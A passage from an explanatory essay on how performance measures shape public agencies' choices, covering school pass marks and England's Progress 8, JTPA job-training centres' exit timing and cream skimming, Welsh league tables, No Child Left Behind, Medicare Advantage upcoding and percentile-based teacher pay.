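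The findings are more consistent about who benefits from a pass rate than about who loses out. Pupils near the pass mark gained in Chicago and Texas, but the pupils who missed out were the weakest in Chicago and the strongest in North Carolina. The difficulty of the test probably accounts for some of the difference. In a city where many pupils are far below a demanding pass mark, the weakest have little chance of reaching it within a year. If the pass mark is low, most of the pupils below it are within reach of it, and a school can neglect those well above it without lowering its pass rate. Reback's maths results suggest that the form of the help matters too.

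### England's move to an average of progress

England changed its headline measure of secondary schools partly to stop them concentrating on pupils near a grade boundary. Until 2016 the measure was the share of pupils with at least five GCSEs at grade C or above, including English and maths. Pupils take these exams at 16, usually in eight or more subjects. A school could raise its figure by turning a pupil's D into a C, but not by moving a pupil from all Fs to all Es or from straight Bs to straight As.

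The replacement, Progress 8, starts from how each pupil did in national tests at the end of primary school. It adds up the pupil's GCSE points across eight subjects, with maths counted twice and English usually counted twice as well, which makes ten slots in all. It then subtracts the average total of pupils across the country who had similar primary results, and divides by ten:

pupil's progress score = (pupil's points − average points of similar pupils) ÷ 10

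The school's score is the mean of its pupils' scores. If a pupil has 52 points and similar pupils average 47, the pupil's score is +0.5, which means half a grade better in each slot. Every extra grade in a given subject now counts equally, whether it takes the pupil from 2 to 3 or from 6 to 7 on the current nine-point scale. Schools no longer gain extra by choosing borderline pupils, though they still have a reason to favour pupils whose grades are easiest to raise.

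A mean creates a different problem, because one very low score can lower it a lot. If a pupil stops attending and gets no grades, and similar pupils average 40 points, that pupil's progress score is −4. If ten pupils in a year group of 100 do this and the other 90 make average progress, the school scores −0.4, close to the −0.5 that the government at first used as its minimum standard. Under the old measure, each of these ten pupils would have counted as one failure, the same as a pupil who missed one grade C.

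A school can keep a pupil's grades out of its results by having the pupil leave before the January of the final GCSE year, when officials record which pupils count. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, uses the term *off-rolling* for removing a pupil without a formal exclusion, or pressing the parents to do so, mainly for the school's benefit. In 2018 Ofsted reported that about 19,000 pupils, or about 4 percent of the year group, had left their state secondary school between January 2016 and January 2017, the year before their exams. Around half did not move to another state-funded school. About 30 percent of those who left had special educational needs, compared with 13 percent of all pupils.

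These numbers do not show why pupils left. Some families had moved abroad, chosen private schools or decided to teach their children at home, and a pupil with special needs may have left for a school that suited them better. It is also unclear how much of the problem came from Progress 8. The Education Policy Institute, a research organisation in London, looked for departures that family moves and other known reasons could not explain. It found them among pupils who finished school in 2011 and 2014, before the new measure applied, as well as in 2017. Schools already had something to gain before Progress 8, because removing a pupil who is likely to fail also raises a pass rate. If 60 of 100 pupils pass, losing one who would have failed lifts the rate to 60.6 percent. Progress 8 increased the gain from removing a pupil with no grades at all.

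In 2018 the Department for Education limited how far below zero a single pupil's score could count, a change that affected about one pupil in a hundred. Suppose the limit for the pupil with no grades were −3. The pupil would then lower the average of a year group of 100 by 0.03 instead of 0.04, so the school would gain less from removing the pupil. It would also gain less from helping, since a tutor who raised the pupil's score from −4 to −3.1 would not change the school's score. This is a small version of the problem with pass marks, because improvement below the limit isn't counted. With so few pupils affected, the drawback is probably acceptable in exchange for a weaker incentive to push them out.

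The department has no new Progress 8 scores to publish in 2026. It cancelled the primary-school tests of 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, so pupils who took their GCSEs in 2025 and 2026 have no starting point for measuring progress. It plans to bring the measure back for pupils finishing in 2027. In November 2025 the government proposed changing how subjects count towards the measure.

### When the agency has a pass mark of its own

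A school can still face a pass mark of its own when a measure of progress replaces the one for its pupils. Texas now gives each school a score out of 100 and a letter grade. According to the Bush Center, a policy institute in Dallas, 70 percent of the score comes from the higher of the school's achievement and progress scores, and 30 percent from narrowing gaps between groups of pupils. A score of 70 earns a C, the lowest acceptable grade, and 69 earns a D. After five unacceptable grades in a row, the state must either close the school or replace the district's elected board.

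The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in January that the state was taking over the Fort Worth district, which would be the second-largest takeover in Texas history unless an appeal succeeded. A school that gets an F has missed by a wide margin, since at least 65 percent of its pupils tested below grade level. But for a school scoring 69 after four bad years, one more point could decide whether it stays open.

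People near a boundary often change their effort or their paperwork to get across it. Heckman and colleagues' volume cites research showing that undergraduates' marks cluster slightly above grade boundaries. It also cites research finding that company sales vary more at the end of the financial year, when firms work out their salespeople's bonuses. The sales could reflect a burst of real effort or a choice of when to record an order, and the two have very different consequences.

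In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) used records from JTPA's large randomised study to try to separate effort from paperwork at the programme's job-training centres. In JTPA's early years, the most important measure was whether a trainee had a job on the day of formally leaving the programme. A centre could delay that day for up to 90 days after the training ended. The best strategy was therefore to release trainees with jobs immediately and keep the others enrolled until they started a job or reached the ninetieth day.

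Centres largely did this. Courty and Marschke estimated that the delay raised the reported employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 percent. The extra people really were in work on the day they left the programme, so centres didn't have to falsify any records. But many would have found those jobs just as quickly if the centre had closed their files when the training ended.

Centres also timed exits to suit their wage target. Waiting for a pay rise risked losing a placement, because about a quarter of people who had a job when they left the programme were no longer in it three months later. When trainees changed jobs during the 90 days, centres tended to record the job that paid more.

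### Clearing the backlog in June

By the end of the programme year on 30 June, a centre that used this strategy had a backlog of people who had finished training but had no job. It could count them in the old year or carry some of them into the new one. Suppose the target is 60 percent, 200 people have already left during the year, and the backlog is 20 people.

| Centre's position on 30 June | Rate so far | Unemployed people released | Final rate |
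|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Far above the target: 140 of 200 in work | 70% | 20 | 63.6% |
| Just above the target: 126 of 200 in work | 63% | 10 | 60% |
| Below the target: 110 of 200 in work | 55% | 20 | 50% |

The centre with 140 people in work can release the whole backlog and still win its award. The centre with 126 can release only as many as the target allows. If N people have left, Nₑ of them are in work and the target is S, that number is

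Nₑ/S − N = 126/0.6 − 200 = 10

The centre with 110 in work has already missed the target, so it loses nothing from a worse result and clears the backlog to improve its chances next year. The strongest and weakest centres behave the same way, but the strongest centre's lead over the middle one shrinks from 7 points to 3.6, while the weakest centre's gap below the middle one grows from 8 points to 10.

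The records fitted this pattern. Centres kept unemployed people on the books longer than employed ones, but for less time if their training had finished in the last three months of the year. In those months, centres far above or far below their employment target released unemployed people sooner than centres close to it. A general habit of tidying up files when the year ended in June would not explain why the centres closest to the target waited longer.

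The ministry could have corrected for shifted dates by expecting higher figures, but Courty and Marschke concluded that the timing also harmed the training. Centres were more likely to cut courses short in June, and people whose training took place in June gained less in earnings from the programme. Gains were also smaller at the centres that manipulated exits most. Courty and Marschke attributed this to staff spending time on managing the figures instead of on trainees. The evidence from June supports this better than the comparison between centres does, because the study covered only 16 centres, and a badly run centre might both train people poorly and rely more on timing.

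The Department of Labor began moving the measurement date in 1988, and after 1992 it based all its outcome measures on people's situation three months after they left. The programme that replaced JTPA measured outcomes six months after people found a job, so centres had less to gain from choosing the exit date. Later work by Courty and Marschke suggests that some centres found a new way to affect the result, by giving former trainees temporary help, such as money for transport, that could keep them in work until the measurement date. Unlike a delayed exit, this help did the trainees some good, but it used money that could have paid for training.

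## Whether the neglect does harm

People may object to cream skimming and parking for several reasons. They may think the programme wastes money, because serving other clients would have produced more jobs or higher earnings. They may accept that the total gain is as large as it could be, but think too much of it goes to people who were already better off. Or they may object that the programme neglects the people it was set up to serve. A centre can deserve one of these complaints without deserving the others. If an hour of help does more for recently unemployed people than for the long-term unemployed, a centre that helps only the recently unemployed wastes no money, but it still neglects the people it was meant to serve if the ministry opened it for the long-term unemployed.

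Each complaint also needs different evidence. To show waste, a critic needs to know how much each kind of client would gain. To show unfairness, the critic must also judge how much one person's gain matters compared with another's. The critic can show a broken promise from the programme's stated purpose and a record of who got help.

The evidence of waste is strongest in heart surgery, where Dranove and colleagues found that spending rose and patients' health worsened after two states published death rates. The best evidence on job training comes from a large experiment.

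### The National JTPA Study

In the late 1980s, 16 of JTPA's about 600 centres took part in the National JTPA Study. After staff accepted applicants, a lottery determined who could enter the programme and who could not use JTPA for 18 months. Researchers surveyed both groups after about 18 months, and a random subsample again after about 30. The organisers had tried to choose centres at random, but so many refused that the study had to rely on volunteers. On average, the volunteers looked much like other JTPA centres.

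In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) used the results for adults to test whether the clients who raised a centre's score were also the ones who gained most. An experiment cannot show this directly, because it measures the average impact on a group but not the impact on any one person, so they tried two indirect methods.

One method was to rank the people offered training by their earnings over the following 18 months, rank the control group the same way, and compare people at matching positions. The impact at the median, for example, is the median earnings of the people offered training minus the median earnings of the control group.

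For women, the impact was zero up to the 20th percentile, because women below that point had no earnings in either group. It was roughly constant at about $800 between the 20th and 90th percentiles, and larger in the top tenth. For men, the impact was fairly flat from the 10th to the 50th percentile, then dipped and rose again, with wide margins of error throughout.

If everyone costs about the same to train, a centre choosing among women in that broad middle range would have added about as much to total earnings whether it took those with good prospects or those with poor ones. This is the efficiency defence of cream skimming, but it also weakens any excuse for the practice, because a centre that favoured women with better prospects over needier ones could not claim to be getting more for the public's money.

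The exception is the bottom fifth. Heckman and colleagues say that aiming services at these women would have a clear downside, since they gained nothing. But the women were placed in this group by what happened to them over the next 18 months, which a caseworker could not foresee when they applied.

The method also assumes that training leaves people in the same order of earnings. Suppose one woman would earn nothing without training and another would earn $10,000, and training swaps their earnings. One gains $10,000 and the other loses $10,000, but the ranked lists of earnings are identical, so the method estimates no impact on either.

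### Whether high scores went with large impacts

The other approach does not need this assumption. Heckman and colleagues divided adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as schooling, race, age, welfare receipt and time since their last job. Because a lottery decided who could enter the programme, they could estimate the average impact for each subgroup. They adjusted for the roughly four in ten people offered a place who never enrolled. Then they checked whether the subgroups that did best on JTPA's official measures also had the largest impacts.

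The measures mostly failed to predict which subgroups the programme helped most. None accounted for more than about an eighth of the variation in impacts between subgroups, and most accounted for far less. Some were negatively related to impact. Among women, each extra dollar in a subgroup's average hourly wage on leaving the programme went with a $578 smaller impact on 18-month earnings, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no relationship. Employment rates were a better guide for men, with seven of eight estimates positive, but seven of the eight were negative for women.

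Measuring people 13 weeks after they left, instead of on the day they left, gave centres less reason to manipulate exits, but it usually weakened the relationship between the score and impact.

Clients with poorer job prospects gained more than others in some comparisons and less in others. Over 30 months, women on welfare gained an estimated $3,624 in earnings, while other women lost $947. Women on welfare had poorer job prospects, so a centre that avoided them would have been wasting money. Among men, those who already had a job when they entered the study gained $2,839 over 18 months, while those outside the labour force lost $2,194. A centre would therefore have done better by choosing the men with jobs, who were the easier clients.

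Only five of 32 such comparisons were statistically significant, and one or two would be expected by chance. The gap between the two groups of women was also very small at 18 months. Heckman and colleagues concluded that cream skimming in JTPA produced only modest gains or losses in efficiency, though they acknowledged that the evidence was noisy. They may have been too confident in calling the effects modest, because the true 30-month gain for women on welfare could plausibly lie anywhere between about $400 and $6,800. A substantial loss in efficiency could therefore have gone undetected in the experiment.

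The conclusion that short-run scores are a poor guide to impact is firmer, because four of the six comparable studies that Heckman and colleagues found also reached it. One of the four, by Burghardt and Schochet (2001), used scores much as a ministry would. It covered Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged young people, and compared centres ranked in the top third for three years running with centres ranked in the bottom third. It found no systematic difference in their impacts. A government that closed the low-scoring centres and expanded the high-scoring ones would have had no reason to expect better results.

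The other two studies had mixed findings. The more favourable one, by Zornitsky and colleagues (1988), covered a project in seven states that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. Higher employment and earnings after the training were associated with larger impacts on earnings. Everyone in the project had been on welfare for at least 90 days and trained for the same kind of job, so differences in their outcomes are more likely to reflect what the training did for them. Heckman and colleagues add that the course probably led few people into further study, which lowers earnings at first and raises them later. JTPA clients, by contrast, differed widely and might get classroom teaching, subsidised work or help with job search.

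### What the experiment could not detect

The experiment covered only people whom staff had already accepted. In Corpus Christi, about two-thirds of applicants never reached the lottery, so nobody knows what they would have gained.

A measure can also do harm by changing the kind of help clients get. Heckman and colleagues give an invented example with two groups of clients.

| | Impact | Score |
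|---|---:|---:|
| Group A, classroom training | 100 | 20 |
| Group A, help with job search | 40 | 40 |
| Group B, classroom training | 30 | 10 |
| Group B, help with job search | 40 | 40 |

If staff cared only about impact, they would send group A to the classroom and help group B look for work, for a combined impact of 140. If they cared only about the score, they would help both groups look for work, and the combined impact would fall to 80. A researcher who studied the results afterwards would find that the two groups had the same score and the same impact, and would see no sign of the loss.

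The experiment might also have missed a benefit. Suppose staff worked harder to get a good score, and this raised every client's earnings by $100. Every subgroup's impact would rise by the same amount, so the relationship between scores and impacts would not change. Heckman and colleagues say that their analysis cannot address this. The only evidence they knew of from a comparable programme was a British study by Simon Burgess and others (2004), which found that incentives raised productivity in small teams but not in large ones.

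The results therefore show that JTPA's scores did not identify the clients who gained most, but not whether clients as a whole would have been better or worse off if the program had not used scores.

### Three ways to value the same gains

Even with perfect estimates of impact, people could disagree about which clients a centre should help. Suppose a centre has 100 clients in each of three groups and can choose between three plans that cost the same. The invented figures below show how many extra people would find work under each plan. The seriously ill clients remain the least likely to have a job in all three.

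| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recently unemployed | 24 | 8 | 4 |
| Long-term unemployed | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| Seriously ill | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Plain sum | 28 | 24 | 14 |
| Weighted sum (weights of 1, 2 and 3) | 32 | 42 | 30 |
| Gain to the worst-off group | 0 | 2 | 6 |

If every job counts equally, Plan 1 has the highest total. It also has the highest placement rate, since the centre's clients and budget are fixed. A ministry that thinks a job matters more to someone with worse prospects can give that person's job a larger weight. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, Plan 2 scores highest. If the ministry puts the worst-off group first and considers the others only to break a tie, it will choose Plan 3.

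Philosophers call the view behind the weighted sum *prioritarianism*. It is hard to apply because somebody has to choose the weights, and no experiment can supply them. But the weights do not always need to be exact. If the ministry gives the same weight to the long-term unemployed and the seriously ill, Plan 2 beats Plan 1 whenever a job for someone in either group counts over a third more than a job for other clients. Many people who disagree about the right weight could agree that it is above that threshold.

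Giving absolute priority to the worst off avoids having to choose a numerical weight, but it can mean large losses for other groups. Moving from Plan 2 to Plan 3 finds work for four more seriously ill people and ten fewer long-term unemployed people. Under the weighted sum, the ministry would accept that exchange only if a job for a seriously ill person counted for more than six times as much as one for a recently unemployed person. Absolute priority would also allow it to give up a hundred jobs elsewhere to gain one for the worst-off group.

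Each approach depends on who counts as worst off. The groups here are ranked by their chance of finding work, but a single parent laid off last month may be poorer than a long-term unemployed person whose spouse earns a good salary.

Over the range of earnings where the women in the JTPA experiment all gained about $800, a plain sum of gains gives no reason to prefer one client to another. But $800 adds 40 percent to the income of a woman who would have earned $2,000, and only 4 percent to that of a woman who would have earned $20,000. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worse off would choose to serve the poorer woman, and by this estimate that choice would not reduce total earnings.

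Giving a client's gains extra weight does not justify spending money on help that does no good, because a gain of zero stays zero at any weight. If the women with no earnings really got nothing from JTPA, the case for helping them supports offering a different service.

### What the programme promised

The JTPA statute set a test of benefit and a test of need, and Heckman and colleagues treat it as an empirical question whether the same people met both. The experiment suggests that staff could make little use of the test of benefit, because the researchers could not tell in advance who would gain more, and caseworkers probably could not either. Need was much easier to judge. A centre that passed over a school dropout for a graduate with better prospects was therefore neglecting a test it could apply, without any reliably predictable gain in impact.

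This complaint does not depend on how much the neglected client would have gained. A parked Work Programme client who had to attend pointless appointments for two years had a grievance even if no contractor could have found them a job. Taxpayers and legislators may also have a grievance if they agreed to pay for one purpose and the money was spent on another.

The principal may be more at fault than the agent. A ministry that tells a centre to serve those in greatest need, and then judges it by its placement rate, gives it instructions that may conflict. A small budget may also make it impossible to help everyone the law names. The centre could then at least tell people that it cannot help them, so that they can look elsewhere.

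### The case for measuring

The alternative to a measured agency may be one that nobody measures, though the critics all compare it with one that serves the right people well. In an unmeasured agency, staff can coast, follow their own preferences or ignore the clients who complain least, so neglect could be worse and would be much harder to see. The Work Programme paid contractors by results and therefore had to count them, which is how the National Audit Office could report that only 11 percent of new Employment and Support Allowance claimants found lasting work. If contractors had received a fixed grant and kept no such records, the same people might have fared as badly without anyone noticing.

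Measurement may also improve total results. When the Dutch benefit administration began paying contractors only for jobs, nearly three more in every hundred unemployed clients found work, though not lasting work. An unmeasured agency is not always worse. Caseworkers in Corpus Christi seem to have favoured needy applicants although the score gave them no incentive to. To find out what measurement does overall, researchers need to compare a place that started or stopped measuring with a similar place that made no such change.

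### Wales without league tables

From 1992, the UK government published the exam results of every secondary school in England and Wales, and newspapers turned them into league tables. In July 2001 the Welsh government stopped publishing the results, but England continued. Pupils in both countries still took the same kind of exams at 16.

Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2013) concluded in *A natural experiment in school accountability* that the change markedly reduced the effectiveness of Welsh schools relative to English ones. The fuller figures here come from their earlier version (2010), for which they matched 193 Welsh schools with 193 similar English schools and compared results before the change with those from 2004 to 2008, allowing for how pupils had done at 14.

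The share of Welsh pupils with at least five good GCSE passes rose from 49.8 to 54.6 percent, but in the matched English schools it rose from 46.4 to 54.7 percent. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that ending the tables left that share 3.4 percentage points lower in Welsh schools than it would otherwise have been. They estimated that the average pupil's results were 1.92 grades lower, roughly the difference between a B and a D in one subject.

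The loss was greatest in schools whose pupils had been doing worst at 14.

| Welsh schools, by pupils' earlier results | Grades per pupil, relative to England | Share with five good passes, relative to England (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lowest quarter | −3.2* | −7.3* |
| Second quarter | −1.9* | −4.2* |
| Third quarter | −2.2* | −2.8* |
| Highest quarter | −0.7 | −0.5 |

Schools with many poor pupils also lost more than schools with few. If these estimates are right, the league tables had been helping the schools that critics of crude measures would most expect them to harm.

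Burgess and colleagues did not find that pupils in Wales became more evenly mixed across schools, either by ability or by family income, after the tables ended. They should have if, as critics also expected, the tables had led popular schools to attract or select able pupils and leave the rest to other schools.

The size of the effect is open to doubt. It was close to zero in 2004, peaked at nearly four grades in 2006 and had fallen to two by 2008. England brought in new vocational qualifications in 2005 and Wales in 2007, timing that closely matches this rise and fall and could help explain it. The researchers reply that such qualifications made up only a small part of pupils' totals, even among the weakest pupils. When they used a more cautious method that collapsed the data into one period before the change and one after, the estimated loss was 1.2 grades, which was still statistically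 significant.

The data also covered whole schools, so they cannot be used to tell which pupils lost out. The share of pupils with five good passes and the average number of grades, which counts improvement at every level, changed by about the same amount relative to their usual variation between schools. If weak schools under pressure from the tables had concentrated on pupils near a grade C, that would mainly have affected the share with five good passes.

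Later international tests seemed to support the finding. Burgess (2011), in *Abolishing school league tables in Wales*, pointed out that Welsh 15-year-olds had fallen further behind English ones in tests that schools cannot easily coach pupils to pass. He acknowledged that many other things could have caused this. In February 2011 the Welsh education minister announced that every school would again publish its results in a common format.

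Wales ended public comparison of schools, but local authorities still collected every school's results and discussed them with the schools. The loss of public comparison seems to have mattered. The effect was no larger where parents had more schools to choose from, so the researchers suspected that schools were responding to the threat of being publicly named as failing as well as to the loss of applicants. Parents could still look up an individual school's results on a Welsh government website, but some schools did not publicise their own. Of 17 secondary schools in Cardiff, 12 reported their latest pass rate on their websites or in their annual reports. The other five had significantly lower results than the local average.

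### Weak pupils under No Child Left Behind

The US No Child Left Behind Act applied to every state at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. But about half the states already had similar accountability systems, so the law changed less for them. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) examined whether scores rose further above their previous trend in the other states. It used a national test that carried no consequences for schools, so teachers had little reason to coach pupils for it.

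By 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' maths scores by about 7 points, or 0.23 standard deviations. The effect on eighth-graders' maths was smaller and less certain, and there was no reliable evidence that reading improved.

Low-scoring pupils shared in the maths gains. Among fourth-graders, the effect was about 4 points larger at the 10th percentile than at the 90th. Gains were also larger for pupils poor enough to qualify for subsidised lunches. Since pupils at the 10th percentile were generally well below their state's pass mark, Dee and Jacob took their gains as evidence against widespread triage.

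Neal and Schanzenbach found that the weakest pupils in Chicago did not benefit, but this finding and the national finding that low scores rose may both be correct. A state's lowest scores can rise because its worst schools improve, even if teachers within some schools give most of their extra attention to pupils near the pass mark. But the national result makes it hard to claim that Chicago was typical.

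The measure may not account for all of the rise in scores. Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, estimated that the law led school districts to spend nearly $600 more per pupil. That spending could have raised scores by itself, though districts might not have found the money without the pressure. Teachers also moved time from science and social studies to the tested subjects, particularly reading, but national science scores showed no detectable harm.

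The law was also not a pure test of judging schools by one average. It rated subgroups too, so a school could not always offset one group's failure with another's success. The maths gains are therefore clearer evidence for measuring schools than for judging them by a single figure.

Disadvantaged pupils gained only slightly more than others, so the gap between them narrowed little. The law also fell far short of its goal of proficiency for every child. Its own pass rates would not have shown some of the gains it produced. Before the law, a fourth-grader at the 10th percentile in the comparison states scored about 186 on the national maths test, and every state's pass mark was equivalent to about 200 or more. A 7-point gain would have left that child failing in every state and added nothing to the school's pass rate.

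## Adjusting, weighting or splitting the measure

Evidence from Wales and No Child Left Behind suggests that measuring schools can help weak pupils, so a principal worried about neglect may do better to fix its measure than abolish it. Most fixes try to make a hard client worth as much to the agent as an easy one. The rest limit what the agent may decide or make the reward matter less.

### Adjusted targets

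If every job centre must get 60 percent of its clients into work, a centre that admits many school dropouts is likely to fail. An adjusted target falls when a centre serves people who are usually harder to place. With two client characteristics, the formula that the US Department of Labor used for JTPA comes down to

target = baseline − (w₁ × share with characteristic 1 + w₂ × share with characteristic 2)

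Officials estimated each weight, w, from a regression on earlier results. The weight is the number of points the employment rate falls for each extra percentage point of clients with that characteristic, if the other recorded characteristics stay the same. In 1992–93 the baseline was 86 percent, and the weights were 0.184 for high-school dropouts and 0.111 for people unemployed for at least 15 weeks. The table uses these weights for two invented centres, on the assumption that all other characteristics lower both targets by 15 points.

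| | Centre East | Centre West |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-school dropouts | 20% | 60% |
| Unemployed for 15 weeks or more | 40% | 80% |
| Points off for dropouts | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| Points off for long unemployment | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Points off for everything else | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Adjusted target | 62.9% | 51.1% |
| Clients in work | 62% | 55% |

East has more clients in work but narrowly misses its target, while West beats its own by about four points. East would have won the award under a flat target of 60 percent.

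With the adjustment, choosing easy clients no longer helps a centre win the award. In the earlier admissions example, type A applicants had a 70 percent chance of work with help and type B had 30 percent. If the formula expects those rates, neither type gives the centre an advantage against its target. A centre that cares at all about impact will then choose type B, because help raises their chances by 20 points, compared with 10 for type A. This works only if the weights are right and the centre knows nothing useful about a client that the formula leaves out.

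JTPA's weights were erratic. In 1992–93, a centre that served only dropouts had a target 18.4 points lower than a centre that served none, but by 1998–99 the difference was only 6.6 points. The allowance for long-term welfare recipients dropped from 23.4 points to 7.9 in a single revision, even counting a new allowance for anyone on cash welfare. These clients are unlikely to have become so much easier to place in two years. Many of the characteristics overlap, so their effects are difficult to separate in a regression, and political considerations also influenced which ones officials included.

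Some people object to adjustment even when the weights are sound. Barnow (2009), in *The Role of Performance Management in Workforce Investment Programs*, asks whether setting a lower target for schools with poor children perpetuates the inequality it is meant to account for. A government could instead set one standard and give more money to the schools that will struggle to meet it. Officials can combine the two policies by using the adjusted figure to judge managers and publishing the raw figure to show how clients are faring.

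JTPA's successor used negotiated targets instead of the formula, though some of those involved said the Department of Labor had simply imposed them. Barnow recommends starting negotiations from a statistical model, as Washington State did. Heckman and colleagues warn that if negotiators base each target on the previous year's results, especially if they expect continuous improvement, an agency has a reason to perform poorly in its early years to leave itself room to improve.

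### What centres did when the weights changed

The Department of Labor revised the weights for every centre at once, which let researchers test whether caseworkers responded to them. Courty, Kim and Marschke (2011), in *Curbing cream-skimming*, found that centres enrolled more people from the groups whose weights had risen, such as dropouts. The extra recruits did worse than other members of the same groups. This suggests that the centres had been taking the most promising members of these groups first, and enrolled less promising ones once the weights rose.

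The study's working-paper version, Courty, Kim and Marschke (2008), used records of about 680,000 adults who left JTPA between 1993 and 1998, a period with three revisions. It compared groups within the same centre and estimated that raising a group's weight by one standard deviation lowered that group's employment rate by about 2 percentage points. The researchers roughly calculated that the same rise in the weight for women would have increased women's share of places by almost 15 percent. But one standard deviation is about 0.13, and the weight for women only moved between 0.05 and 0.07, so the real revisions must have had much smaller effects on how many women got in.

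This is better evidence about caseworkers than a comparison of trainees with eligible people, because few applicants can have known that the weights existed. However, the effect on enrolment was smaller and no longer statistically clear when the researchers left out welfare recipients, who made up about 40 percent of the adults. Centres' enrolment also did not respond clearly to the separate weights for the wage target.

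Courty and colleagues also argue that selection within groups matters little, because the 2-point effect is tiny compared with the 43-point spread in employment rates between groups. That comparison is weak because many groups contained only one or two people. The average centre had about 180 clients a year in the data, spread over hundreds of possible groups. The employment rate in a group of one is either 0 or 100 percent, so chance alone would produce a very wide spread. In Britain, Carter and Whitworth found that nearly all the variation in who got lasting work lay within the official payment groups. Neither an adjusted target nor a higher fee for each hard group can address that variation.

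### Recording more diagnoses

An adjustment also gives agents a reason to change what they record about their clients. The costliest known example is Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people entitled to Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum for each member and raises it for members with more serious diagnoses. Insurers would otherwise profit by attracting healthy people, but the adjustment lets them profit by recording more illness. In traditional Medicare, diagnoses do not affect most payments to doctors and hospitals.

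Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that people in private plans had risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. To separate heavier recording of diagnoses from sicker members, they looked at whole local markets. When people in a county switch from one kind of insurance to the other, the average health of the county's population does not change, so a rise in its average recorded risk probably comes from the recording.

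The government pays more for the same person whether the extra diagnoses are accurate or false. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, lists both fuller documentation and fraud among their causes.

In UT Austin's *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion* (2015), Geruso proposed giving less weight to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate. But a person who really has one of those illnesses then becomes less profitable, so the insurer again has a reason to avoid them. The government has since phased in a new formula designed to reduce the effect of differences in how diagnoses are recorded. MedPAC put the gap in risk scores at about 14 percent in 2024 and projects about 10 percent for 2026. By law, officials also deduct at least 5.9 percent from every private plan's scores, which would leave a gap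 of about 4 percent, worth $22 billion this year.

The size of the gap is in dispute. In *MedPAC*, a memo for a group that promotes Medicare Advantage, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by government officials that puts it at only 1.5 to 2 percent. The gap's recent fall may not last. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* that the gap has tended to grow when policy stays the same, and MedPAC (2026) cautioned in June that insurers may adapt to the new formula.

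A flat deduction applies equally to all insurers, although their recording differs greatly. In 2024, 16 percent of members were in plans whose recording was less inflated than the deduction assumed, so the government underpaid those plans on this count. Meanwhile, eight organisations had average scores more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare's.

MedPAC attributes a larger sum, $57 billion, to who joins private plans. These plans attract more people who cost less than their risk scores predict, which resembles a job centre enrolling the most promising dropouts. Insurers may not be choosing them, since some people use less care than others with the same diagnoses. But differences that a detailed formula leaves out can account for large sums.

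### Ranking pupils against similar pupils

Schools can avoid estimating weights by comparing each pupil only with pupils who started the year at the same level. Barlevy and Neal (2012) proposed paying teachers this way in *Pay for Percentile*. Officials group all the pupils in the school system who began the year with the same attainment in similar classes, then rank each group on a test at the end of the year. A teacher scores 0.7 for a weak pupil who finishes ahead of 70 percent of those who started equally weak, and 0.4 for a strong pupil who finishes ahead of 40 percent of those who started equally strong. The teacher's bonus is proportional to the sum of these scores.

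Barlevy and Neal (2011) explain why this should spread effort properly, using a model in which a pupil's skill at the end of the year is

final skill = g(starting skill) + t + αe + luck

Here t is the effort that the teacher puts into teaching the whole class, e is the effort spent tutoring that pupil, and α is how much each unit of tutoring adds. Now match the pupil with another teacher's pupil who has the same starting skill. The term g(starting skill) is the same for both and cancels out, so the chance that the first pupil finishes ahead depends only on the two teachers' efforts and on luck:

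chance of winning = H(t − t′ + α(e − e′))

The dashes mark the other teacher's efforts, and H is the cumulative distribution of the difference in luck. If both teachers make the same effort, a little more tutoring raises the chance of winning by αh(0) per unit, where h(0) is the slope of H at zero. This increase does not depend on the pupil's starting skill, so an hour with the weakest pupil improves the teacher's chance of a bonus as much as an hour with the strongest. If society values a unit of skill at R, a bonus of R/h(0) for each contest won makes the teacher's expected gain from a unit of tutoring Rα, which equals the tutoring's value to society.

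The scheme has no pass mark, so there are no borderline pupils to favour. A very poor result does limited damage because no pupil can earn less than zero, whereas in England's Progress 8 one pupil with no grades can pull down a school's mean. Because only ranks count, officials can set a completely different test every year, which makes it harder for teachers to coach pupils for familiar questions.

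The simple model assumes that teachers are equally able, that tutoring works equally well for every pupil and that luck has the same spread at every level. If weak pupils' results are more erratic, perhaps because they miss more school, a little tutoring is less likely to decide who finishes ahead, and the teacher again earns less from an hour with them. The model also gives equal weight to everyone's learning, so it removes a bias against weak pupils without giving them priority. Barlevy and Neal say their scheme would not stop cheating or reward skills that the tests miss, such as creativity. Half the contests are lost however much everybody learns, so the results can't show whether pupils as a whole are improving. Barlevy and Neal recommend tracking that with a separate test that has nothing at stake.

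Two randomised trials in rural China support the idea. In *Pay by Design*, Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2019) assigned teachers in 216 schools to one of three kinds of bonus. Teachers paid by percentile did better than those paid by their class's average score or average gain, and the benefits spread widely among pupils.

Chang, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested a version with larger rewards for improving weaker pupils' results. Average achievement rose by 0.10 standard deviations, and low achievers' by 0.15. Weighting the reward gives weak pupils a priority that the original scheme does not. Neither result shows whether the schemes would keep working for many years, once teachers had learned to exploit them.

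### A minimum for every group

A principal can also set a minimum for each group, so that success with one group cannot make up for failure with another. Of the two job centres that each had half their clients in work, Centre A placed 90 percent of the recently unemployed and 10 percent of the long-term unemployed, while Centre B placed 70 and 30 percent. If the ministry required at least 20 percent in each group, Centre A would fail and Centre B would pass.

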